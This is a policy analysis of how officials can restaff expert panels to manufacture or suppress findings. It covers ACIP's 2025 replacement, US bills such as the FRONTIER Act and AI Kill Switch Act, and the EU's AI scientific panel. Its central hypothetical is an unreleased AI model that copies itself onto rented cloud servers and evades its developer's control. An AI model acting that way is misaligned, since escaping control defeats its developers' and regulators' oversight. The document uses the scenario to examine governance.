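# Protecting an expert panel that certifies AI emergencies from political restaffing

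## What a certifying panel does and how new members can change its finding

A certifying panel is a group of experts whose formal finding that an emergency exists triggers, permits or supports government action. The US government already relies on something close to this in public health, where a committee's vote on a vaccine helps decide whether insurers must pay for it. A similar panel could judge whether an AI system has caused an emergency. Such a panel is vulnerable because whoever appoints the experts may be able to change the finding by replacing them. Restaffing means replacing all or most of a panel at once, outside the normal expiry of terms. US agencies tend to call it "reconstitution" or a "reset."

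Suppose an AI company discovers that a model it has not released has copied itself onto rented cloud computers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses this scenario to ask who would detect such an event, which agency would be responsible for it and what legal powers could stop it. Suppose also that Congress has created a panel of nine experts, and that if a majority finds an emergency, the government may order cloud providers to shut the machines down. Six members think the evidence is good enough and three do not. The cabinet secretary who appoints the members wants a no, because the company is the country's strongest and a shutdown would set it back by months. Without disputing any of the evidence, the secretary could replace two of the six with people who lean toward no, which would turn a 6–3 vote for an emergency finding into a 5–4 vote against. A secretary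 who wanted a yes could use the same method.

New members can change the panel's finding without lying. They can accept the fact that the model copied itself and still reach a different conclusion about whether that amounts to an emergency. That judgment depends on how likely further harm is and how much risk people should tolerate, and qualified people disagree about both in good faith. The more room there is for disagreement, the more the finding depends on who is chosen for the panel.

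### Why governments ask experts, and how far the answer binds them

Officials hand such questions to outsiders mainly because they lack the knowledge to answer them. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide written for Congress (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), describes outside expertise as the usual purpose of federal advisory committees and adds that a committee can give officials a forum for controversial subjects. Experts are also more believable. An order to switch off data centers will meet resistance, and independent specialists may persuade people whom a cabinet secretary cannot. Finally, an official who gains new powers in an emergency is badly placed to judge whether there is one.

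The last two benefits disappear if the official controls the answer. Restaffing lets an official keep the experts' signatures while choosing what they sign.

How much an official gains by restaffing the panel depends on the finding's legal effect. If the finding is advisory, officials may act against it or without it. If it is a legal precondition, officials may act only if the panel certifies an emergency, but they can still choose not to act. If it is self-executing, it takes effect when the panel votes, without a further decision by an official.

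Real committees can be several of these at once. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccine use, and different statutes give its votes different force. Murphy (2026), the federal judge in a lawsuit over the committee, reviewed these statutes in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers must cover vaccines that have an ACIP recommendation in effect, and a recommendation takes effect only after the CDC director adopts it, so ACIP's vote is a precondition for required coverage. Under the Vaccines for Children program, the health secretary must buy vaccines for the states according to a list that ACIP establishes, so its vote is close to self-executing. For the immunization schedules as a whole, Murphy concluded at this preliminary stage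 that the CDC must at least consider ACIP's recommendations before it adopts a schedule. This requirement is weaker because an official can consider advice and then reject it.

These differences change who has a reason to restaff. In the case of the escaped model, the finding is a precondition, so a government that preferred not to act could decline to even after a 6–3 vote. It would restaff the panel only to avoid refusing in public. A government that wanted the shutdown power but faced a reluctant panel would have a much stronger motive, because new members would give it that power. With a self-executing finding, both a government that wants the shutdown and one that opposes it have a strong motive to restaff.

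### What US law requires of such panels

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) is the main US law on how the federal government sets up and runs panels of outside advisers. Stuessy and Marchsteiner counted 1,021 committees under it in fiscal year 2023. Under the act (U.S. Code, 2024), these committees can only advise unless a statute or presidential directive specifically allows them to do more. A certifying panel would therefore need such a provision to have legal force.

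A committee may not meet or act until its charter is filed. The charter sets out the committee's purpose, its duties, the official it reports to and roughly how often it will meet. Meetings are open to the public unless the president or the agency head gives written reasons for closing them. Membership must be fairly balanced in points of view and in the functions the committee performs. Safeguards must also keep the official who appoints the members, and any special interest, from inappropriately influencing the advice. Congress addressed these last two requirements first to its own committees, as instructions for drafting legislation, and then told the president and agency heads to follow them "to the extent they are applicable." Courts have had to decide how much that phrase requires.

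Despite these rules, officials have wide freedom to choose and dismiss members. FACA does not specify how officials must appoint members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, rewrote the detailed regulations in December 2025. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them unless a statute, a presidential directive or another founding document provides otherwise. This is at-will removal, which means the appointing official can dismiss members at any time and for any reason. The same official has sole discretion over the length of their terms. The regulations also make the agency head responsible for procedures that protect a committee from inappropriate influence by the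 appointing authority, but the agency head usually is the appointing authority.

An official can also stop a panel without removing any members. A federal employee must call or approve each meeting and attend it, and may adjourn it if they decide that doing so is in the public interest. For most committees, the same employee approves the agenda. Committees expire after two years unless someone renews them or a statute sets a different term. Even a committee that Congress created must file a new charter every two years, and it can take no other action until it does. ACIP's charter expired on April 1, 2026, according to *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), a review by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center at the University of Minnesota.

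A powerful panel may fall outside FACA. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts committees that mainly do operational work, such as making government decisions, rather than give advice. A panel with a self-executing finding would probably count as operational. FACA would then not require it to have fairly balanced membership or open meetings, though its own statute could. The CIA's committees are also exempt, as are those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence when the director determines that national security prevents compliance. These exemptions could matter for AI because some of the evidence is likely to be secret.

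### Ways to control the answer without arguing the evidence

An official who wants a particular finding, or wants to prevent one, has at least eight methods available:

- Dismiss everyone, as Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did in June 2025 to the 17 ACIP members whose replacement Murphy reviewed.
- Let terms lapse and decline to reappoint the members who would vote the wrong way, which can be slow on a panel like ACIP, where Drug Topics (2026) put terms at up to four years.
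- Add seats, so that on the nine-member AI panel four new opponents would turn a 6–3 finding into a 6–7 defeat.
- Change who is eligible, as in the ACIP charter of April 2026, whose looser wording on expertise a Stanford physician, quoted in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, called "broad enough to seat almost anyone with a health-adjacent title."
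- Rewrite the charter so that the panel faces a different question, as Neergaard reported in *The Trump administration just updated rules for CDC's vaccine advisory panel* (2026) of the same document, which points ACIP toward gaps in vaccine safety research and the cumulative effects of shots.
- Leave seats empty until the panel lacks a quorum, the minimum number of members for a valid vote, which is the state in which Kennedy said in June 2026 that a court ruling had left ACIP, according to Drug Topics.
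- Bypass the panel, as the CDC's acting director did in January 2026 when, in Murphy's account, he cut the routine childhood vaccines from seventeen to eleven without involving ACIP.
- Set up a rival panel, as Energy Secretary Chris Wright did in 2025 with five climate scientists he picked himself, a case the Los Angeles Times covered in *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

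Some of these changes look like ordinary administration, and sometimes they are. A health department spokesman told Neergaard that the ACIP charter renewal was a routine statutory requirement and signaled no broader policy shift. Renewal every two years is routine, but the lawyer for the pediatricians suing the department saw the changes as part of a continued effort to undermine the committee. An outsider can tell which description is right only by comparing the old charter with the new one.

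A statute that only forbids mass dismissal leaves the other seven methods on the list open, and officials can combine them. The health department and the CDC used four of the eight on ACIP within about ten months.

### Manufactured and suppressed findings

Someone who controls a panel's membership can control its finding, which creates two dangers. One is a manufactured finding, where they choose members who will certify an emergency. The other is a suppressed finding, where a real emergency goes uncertified because they chose, removed or declined to appoint members to prevent certification.

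The obvious motive for seeking a finding of emergency is to gain emergency powers. Writers who start from quite different places agree that these powers invite abuse. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* describes a US system open to presidential misuse, and cites a president who considered using emergency powers while trying to overturn an election. Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, quote two Berkeley law professors who defend some uses of emergency powers but concede that executives have often used emergencies to get around the normal process. On AI in particular, Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophe could normalize state and federal officials' use of such powers before any actual emergency occurs. An official might use an AI emergency to take control of scarce computing power, or to halt one developer while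 a favored rival carries on.

An official may restaff a panel for sincere reasons. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared on the Senate floor that AI is a national emergency. Gioino (2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one and that the speech changed no law. Sanders has no panel to restaff, and nothing suggests he would want to. But an official who shared his conviction and faced a panel that disagreed could sincerely see new members as a correction.

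An official might suppress a finding to protect an industry, or a national lead over a foreign rival, from the shutdown that the finding might bring. There is little direct evidence of this motive in AI policy. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion piece, points to the Trump administration's repeal of President Biden's AI governance framework and its proposal to cut the budget of the federal standards agency by more than 40 percent. These actions show a preference for less regulation, but they are not direct evidence that officials would suppress a warning.

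The best analogy is the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 endangerment finding, a formal determination that greenhouse gases threaten health. Much US climate regulation rested on it until the agency rescinded it in February 2026. The agency made the finding itself, without a panel, but an official who dislikes a regulation has the same reason to attack the finding it depends on in either case. Wright's five scientists wrote a report that the agency cited 22 times in its proposal to repeal the finding, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026). On April 19, 2025, a political official emailed the group its "exact charge," an update on the science relevant to the endangerment determination. Members learned in another email five days later that the agency would wait for their work and include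 it in its rulemaking.

The Environmental Defense Fund was a plaintiff in the case and criticizes the report, but the emails come from government records. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) independently reported that the judge ruled the department had formed the group unlawfully. FACA governs how officials form and run a committee, so the ruling does not settle whether the scientists were right.

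A suppressed finding is harder to notice than a manufactured one, which comes with a document, then orders, then people with a strong reason to object to them. Suppression may leave only a vacant seat, a postponed meeting or a 4–5 vote that looks like honest disagreement. The Progressive adds that an AI catastrophe, unlike an oil spill, might not be obvious. In the case of the escaped model, hardly anyone outside the company and the panel would know there had been anything to certify. Requiring a larger majority for certification is the natural defense against false alarms, but it makes suppression easier. If the nine-member panel needs seven votes, an official must control seven seats to manufacture a finding but only three to block one.

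## Who would declare an AI emergency under current laws and bills

As of early December 2026, no US law appears to give an expert panel the job of certifying an AI emergency. Two bills introduced in Congress in July would let the government halt a dangerous model, and both leave the decision to a cabinet secretary. The closest existing equivalent is a European Union panel of 60 experts, which can send regulators a formal warning about a model, though the regulators can decline to act on it.

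### What the US government has now

US officials who want to stop an AI model today have to use a law written for another purpose. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Lieu's office called this awkward, though it was promoting a bill that would create a power specifically for stopping models.

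The White House has added two bodies that somewhat resemble expert panels. One is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump announced in October. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, runs it and that its vice chairs are also government officials. Clayton has promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The other body comes from an accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the accord commits the companies to outside auditors and an independent committee to review their findings. Because the accord is voluntary, a warning from that committee would have no legal force of its own.

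### The FRONTIER Act's definition of an emergency

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the more detailed of the two bills. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's work on a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

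Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
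- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk." This definition is less narrow than it seems, because a catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm, and that possibility could be "present" today even if the harm is years away. A Secretary could find an imminent risk in any model that can help build a bioweapon, or could wait for evidence that someone is building one. The text allows both readings, so whoever holds the office has a lot of discretion.

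The escaped model from the earlier example would meet the third condition, since it has evaded its developer's control. The Secretary would still have to judge whether 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage were foreseeable. Even then, an order under section 8 restricts the developer's own development, deployment or internal use of a model, and it binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. A cloud company that unknowingly rents machines to a runaway copy may not be bound. The bill may therefore work better against a company that refuses to stop than against a model that has already escaped.

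### How an order under section 8 would work

1. **Referral.** The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a private verifier that the government has licensed. A verifier that determines a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
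2. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and can restrict the model immediately, with no technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this by explaining in writing why there is no time.
3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary, or a hearing officer whom the Secretary picks, must hold it, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
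4. **Final order.** A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. Before then the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk in question, the finding must include an assessment that applies them.
5. **Renewal.** A final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding on the current facts each time, and must rescind it once the danger has passed.
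6. **Court review.** Apart from constitutional claims, no court can touch a provisional order until a final order exists. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can set a final order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Suing does not pause the order.

Congress gets a copy of every order within three days. Violating one could cost a company $10 million per day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

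The Secretary's written finding is a legal precondition, like the nine-member panel's finding in the earlier example. Under the bill, the Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security before making the finding, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary.

No experts in this process could block the Secretary. The bill mentions expert panels once, in section 3, among the rules that the Under Secretary must write. Those panels would advise on issuing and revoking verifiers' licenses and would have no part in an emergency finding. The bill leaves the panels' formation to the Under Secretary's regulations and has no rule on who can dismiss their members. If the regulations have no such rule either, members could probably be removed at will, which is the default for federal advisory committees.

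The panels could still matter indirectly, because it is licensed verifiers who must raise the alarm. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if he or she finds, for example, that advances in technology have made the verifier's methods obsolete. AI changes so fast that an official who disliked a verifier's warnings could often argue that its methods were obsolete.

### What the bill does about false alarms and missed ones

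Having no certifying panel does not remove the risk of political restaffing. If the Secretary of Commerce made the finding, changing it would take one replacement, compared with two on the nine-member panel, and a president can dismiss the Secretary at any time.

The bill protects reasonably well against a manufactured finding once a final order exists, because the reasons are in writing, Congress has them, and a judge can read them. Protection is weaker in the first 45 days, when a Secretary who wanted to hold back one company for a rival's benefit could stop its best model on a preliminary determination, conduct the hearing in-house, and face no court review of the evidence. However, the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

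A Secretary would face much less resistance to suppressing a finding. Section 8 sets no deadline for answering a verifier's referral and does not require the Secretary to explain a refusal. It lets developers challenge orders but provides no way to challenge a failure to issue one. A Secretary who disliked an inherited provisional order could also let it expire. The restriction on repeat orders would then make it hard for a successor to revive it on the same evidence.

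Nobody else in the federal government could fill the gap either. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, who cosponsors the bill, describes section 8 as "the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model" on these grounds. The text explicitly binds the president too. This guards against abuse by stopping officials from using an export law to get around the bill's safeguards. But it also lets one unwilling official block the whole government from acting on these grounds, at least until the president replaces that official.

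One provision would make suppression harder to hide by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive verifiers' reports, including the supplemental reports that must assess whether a new problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A state could not issue the federal order, but its attorney general might know that a verifier had warned of such a risk and that no federal action had followed.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and a draft that relies on a judge

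Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day that Obernolte introduced his bill. The act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep a working way to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu's office describes a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, and does not mention an expert panel.

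Consultation involves more people in the decision, but the president can dismiss all three officials at will, and the Director of National Intelligence also runs Trump's AI task force. A president who wanted a particular answer would therefore have little need to replace anyone.

The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both. Under the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, no other law authorizes a restriction on imminent-risk grounds unless that law expressly refers to section 8. Without such a reference in the Kill Switch Act, a company facing a shutdown order from Homeland Security would have an obvious argument that the order was void, and its lawyers would be making that argument during the emergency.

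Anthropic has circulated a third approach among a few congressional offices. Under its draft, as Lau and colleagues describe it, outside evaluators would report imminent risks within 72 hours, and the Commerce Department could then ask a federal court to block the model. The casualty and damage thresholds resemble the FRONTIER Act's. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than that bill, and the company said it would reconsider the thresholds. One advantage of the draft is that a federal judge would make the finding. Federal judges have life tenure, so an administration could not manufacture a finding by replacing the judge with a friendlier one midway through a case. The draft does little to stop an administration from suppressing a finding, however, because the court can consider a risk only if Commerce brings it a request.

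Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Lau and colleagues still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal on November 2, and there is no sign that the Kill Switch Act has gone further. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

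Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choices. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form any AI legislation would take. A new draft could add a certifying panel to section 8. The Secretary could keep the power to issue a 45-day provisional order, and the panel could decide within that time whether the evidence justified a final one.

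### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has gone further in giving experts a formal role. Its main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, provides for a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The Commission announced the panel's first 60 members on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They serve renewable 24-month terms, and most work at universities.

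The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets members start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but sending it requires a simple majority of the whole panel, which is 31 votes when every seat is full. It gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to use its enforcement powers, which range from demanding information to asking a company to restrict or withdraw a model. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

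An alert therefore requires the AI Office to make a decision but does not determine which one. The regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, although the office must give them when it turns down a panel request for information. The two-week limit is also not firm, because the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it.

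Getting evidence is harder for the panel than voting on it. A member whom the Commission has put in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a model's developer, but only if at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, supports the request. The AI Office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. The experts may therefore depend on the AI Office for the evidence they need to warn that office.

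The panel has already taken up the kind of event that a certifying panel would face. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The European Commission's public page about the panel lists these subjects but gives no outcome. The regulation does not name qualified alerts among the documents the Commission must publish, though an alert might count as an "opinion," which it does name. An outsider might well be unable to tell whether the panel had voted down an alert, sent one that the AI Office closed, or never held a vote.

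### Could the Commission replace the whole panel in 2028?

During a term, members have something close to for-cause protection. The Commission can end the term of an expert who resigns, breaks the confidentiality rules or fails the independence requirements, which bar members from working for an AI provider and require them to declare their interests. Giving an unwelcome opinion is not one of the grounds for dismissal. However, the Commission and its AI Office judge for themselves whether a member has broken the rules, which weakens the protection. After a dismissal, the Commission appoints a replacement for the rest of the term, normally from a reserve list of qualified applicants it did not choose the first time.

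All 60 seats should come open together around June 2028, because the regulation treats the panel as having a single term of office. The Commission sets the number of experts for each term, the reserve list lasts as long as the term, and a replacement serves only the remainder. Members can be renewed, but they have no right to it, and the regulation contains no test for deciding who is. The Commission is supposed to aim for "continuity of expertise" when it fills a vacancy mid-term, but not when it fills the entire panel.

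So the Commission could replace every member in 2028 without dismissing anyone, which staggered terms would have prevented. Replacing members whose terms expired normally is not strictly restaffing, but it could have the same effect on the panel's next vote.

To choose new members, the Commission must hold a public call for applicants, pick people with relevant expertise and no ties to AI providers, and publish their names, résumés and declarations of interest. It must also appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that qualified people apply. These rules would make it hard to fill the panel with cronies, but the Commission could still choose, from hundreds of well-qualified researchers, those who think talk of AI emergencies is overblown or those who are too quick to see one.

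An even simpler way to weaken the panel would be to delay appointing its next members. When the European Commission recruited the current panel, it closed applications on September 14, 2025, and announced the members the following June. The regulation has no provision for members to stay on until their successors arrive. If the Commission opened the next call late and worked at the same pace, Europe could go months without a panel able to issue an alert, and the Commission could truthfully blame slow recruitment.

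There is no sign that the Commission plans any of this, and its motive would be weaker than a US official's under a binding panel, because it can close an alert it dislikes and can use its powers without one. The present Commission should also still be in office in 2028, so largely the same people would choose the next panel. The danger is greater for a country that copies the EU's appointment rules but gives its panel's findings real legal force.

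| Body | Who makes the finding | Who appoints them | Who can dismiss them | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | President, with Senate consent | President, at will | Precondition for a final order restricting a model |
| FRONTIER Act, expert panels (bill) | No emergency finding; panels advise on verifiers' licenses | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Advisory |
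| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | President, with Senate consent | President, at will | Permits a slowdown or shutdown order |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | President, with Senate consent | Congress, by impeachment | Court order blocking a model |
| EU scientific panel (in force) | Majority of the panel's members | European Commission | Commission or its AI Office, for breaching independence or confidentiality rules | AI Office must decide whether to act, and may decline |

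## The 2025 replacement of the CDC vaccine committee

On June 9, 2025, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, and two days later he named the first of their successors. The European Commission, by contrast, would have to wait until 2028 to replace its whole scientific panel. The new ACIP members changed federal advice on several vaccines. In March 2026 a judge suspended most of them, and the committee stopped meeting.

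### How ACIP worked before 2025

The government created ACIP in 1964 to replace a series of temporary committees, because there were more vaccines and vaccine policy was getting more complicated. Rochelle Walensky, CDC director from 2021 to 2023, gave this history in a conference talk, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). Working groups went through the research and drafted proposals. The full committee then reviewed the evidence in public, using a set framework that covered benefits, harms, cost, feasibility and public acceptance, before voting.

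The health secretary has long had the power to appoint members. Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul* (2026) explains that, in practice, scientific and medical organizations nominated candidates, officials at the CDC and the health department vetted them, and seats opened on a rotating basis. Murphy, the judge in the later lawsuit, said this rigorous screening had been a hallmark of the committee for decades. Rotation slows the replacement of members when a secretary waits for seats to open, but it didn't stop the secretary from dismissing everyone at once in 2025.

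Kennedy had a lot to gain from controlling the committee, because its influence extends beyond insurance coverage and the Vaccines for Children program. Medicaid's requirement to cover adult vaccines and pharmacists' authority to give shots also rely on the committee's recommendations, according to CIDRAP's *Still no ACIP quorum, collapsing lawsuits, and vaccine questions answered*. Many state laws refer to them too. The committee behind these recommendations costs about $1.2 million a year to run, according to the CDC's estimates in the Federal Register (2026).

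### The dismissals and the new appointments

Kennedy promised senators at his confirmation hearing that he would not alter ACIP, CIDRAP reported. He took office on February 13, 2025, and the existing members met as usual that April.

Kennedy made his first big change to vaccine advice without consulting the committee, ACIP. On May 27 he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. The CDC dropped its recommendation for pregnant women, but for children it only replaced the routine recommendation with "shared clinical decision-making," which means there is no default and the family decides with a doctor. In court, the government did not dispute that nobody had consulted ACIP.

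Thirteen days later Kennedy dismissed the committee. He announced it in *The Wall Street Journal* as a step to restore public trust in vaccines, and he also accused the old members of conflicts of interest. The new committee first met 16 days after the dismissals, on June 25. Murphy found that the government had replaced the old members without any of the usual screening.

Kennedy appointed more members on September 11, 2025, and January 13, 2026. The department announced two more on February 27, after the plaintiffs had asked the court to block the new committee.

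By August 1, 2025, Kennedy had also ended medical societies' participation in ACIP's working groups, where their representatives had long reviewed clinical evidence. He did so on the grounds that the societies were "special interest groups." This got less attention than the dismissals, but it may matter nearly as much, because the working groups draft the language on which the committee votes. An official who controls the drafting can narrow the choices before any member votes. An AI panel would have the same weakness if a separate staff or subgroup wrote the findings that members accept or reject.

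### What the new members decided

Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) lists the committee's decisions by date. These are the main ones that changed an earlier position:

| Meeting | Subject | Earlier position | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 25–26, 2025 | Flu vaccines with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | Providers could use them | Stop using them |
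| September 18–19, 2025 | COVID-19 vaccines | Routine, until Kennedy's May order changed this for children | Individual decision for adults and children |
| September 18–19, 2025 | Combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox shot | Preferred over separate shots in some situations | Give the chickenpox vaccine separately |
| December 4–5, 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccine at birth, if the mother tests negative | Recommended for all newborns | Individual decision |

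The CDC or the health department adopted all of these recommendations. On thimerosal, the committee in effect raised an alarm, while on COVID-19 and hepatitis B it withdrew a standing recommendation to vaccinate. The same members, appointed by the same official, became more cautious about a product and treated disease as less urgent. A restaffed AI panel might likewise certify one emergency too easily and miss another.

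The new members also made some recommendations that Kennedy's critics would have wanted. In June they recommended clesrovimab, a new antibody shot that protects infants against the respiratory virus RSV, and reaffirmed annual flu vaccination for nearly everyone aged six months and older.

Kennedy's appointees did not always vote as a block. The hepatitis B change passed by 8 to 3, although he had picked everyone who voted. This is decent evidence that choosing the members does not fully determine how each of them votes. But an official needs only enough votes to pass a measure, and the three dissenters put their disagreement on the record without changing the outcome. They could have blocked the change only if the rules had required more than eight votes.

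How the committee reached that decision is also disputed. Kevin Ault, a professor of obstetrics and gynecology, former ACIP member and critic of the new committee, told CIDRAP that the committee had concentrated on a single study that fit Kennedy's view and passed over dozens of others on the birth dose. If he is right, the members didn't need to dispute most of the evidence because they could leave it out of their review.

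Before 2025, the CDC had used the individual decision-making category for only four vaccines, and only for specific age groups with certain risk characteristics, according to Murphy. Insurance still covers vaccines in this category, but HHS's own *Request for Information* (2026) cites evidence that the label has effects. In a survey it cites, about 90 to 95 percent of physicians said these recommendations took more time than routine ones, and fewer than half knew that insurance covered the vaccines. It also cites some evidence that fewer people get vaccines in this category.

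### Going around a committee that Kennedy had chosen

By January 2026 Kennedy had appointed every voting member of ACIP, but the department still made its largest change without the committee, cutting the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. Jim O'Neill, the CDC's acting director, made the cut on January 5, after the president had told the department to "fast track" a comparison with other countries' schedules. O'Neill acted on recommendations from the heads of the National Institutes of Health, the Food and Drug Administration, and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, none of whom belonged to the CDC or ACIP at the time. He also relied on talks with health officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark.

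Speed is one likely reason O'Neill bypassed a friendly committee. The new ACIP had needed three meetings over six months to change its position on a handful of vaccines, and he changed the status of more than that in one memorandum. Public meetings and a framework for reviewing evidence slow a committee down even when its members are sympathetic, and three of them had just voted no. So restaffing a panel doesn't guarantee that officials will then use it. They may prefer a faster route unless the law requires the panel's vote before they can act.

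Officials had overridden ACIP before Kennedy. In September 2021 the committee voted against recommending COVID-19 boosters for adults under 65 on the basis of their jobs, and Walensky, then the CDC director, recommended them anyway. HHS cites this episode in its *Request for Information* and argues that such overrides make people doubt whether federal advice comes from the process that is supposed to produce it. That criticism seems fair, and it applies at least as strongly to O'Neill's decision in January 2026, because there was no committee vote to compare it with, whereas in 2021 the public could see what the committee had concluded and that the director disagreed.

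The director's job was also unstable. Susan Monarez was fired in the summer of 2025 after less than a month in the role. O'Neill served for less than six months, and Jay Bhattacharya has been acting director since February 2026 while also running the National Institutes of Health. Because most ACIP recommendations take effect only when the director adopts them, protecting the committee alone would have left the adoption decision unprotected.

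### The court order and a year without a vote

On March 16, 2026, Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members because he concluded that the new committee probably violated FACA. He also suspended the votes the committee had taken since June 11, 2025, and the January 2026 schedule. The ruling mostly restored the January 2025 vaccine schedules.

The order left Kennedy's May 2025 change on COVID-19 vaccines in force, even though he had made it without the committee. The June vote on clesrovimab, which hardly anyone had objected to, lost its effect along with the others. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether any federal recommendation for that shot remains, which could affect whether insurers have to cover it.

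#### Two charters in six weeks

Three weeks after the order, the department published CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP); Notice of Charter Renewal* (2026). The notice listed toxicology and biostatistics among the specialties the agency would balance, and it gave the Secretary the job of selecting all members, including the chair and vice chair.

The renewal then failed because the CDC had missed a deadline for public notice under the revised advisory committee regulations. On May 19 it withdrew the notice, acknowledged that the charter had lapsed, and re-established the committee for two years. During the weeks of the lapse, ACIP could not have voted even with full membership. Nothing suggests that anyone missed the deadline on purpose. But an official who wanted to disable an AI panel for a month or two could miss a similar deadline deliberately, and the intent would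 be hard to prove.

CIDRAP found that the May charter, unlike the April one, does not single out mRNA vaccines for safety reviews or require specific specialists such as a toxicologist. It calls only for members who together have "a balanced range of scientific, clinical, and public health expertise." The charter also has no rule on how often the committee must meet, and it directs members to consider ways of preventing disease besides vaccines.

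#### Who is to blame for the missing quorum

Murphy's order left ACIP with two of its 15 appointees, presumably the two appointed in February. Wikipedia's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* gives the quorum as eight, so if that number still applies, Kennedy would need at least six more members to hold a vote.

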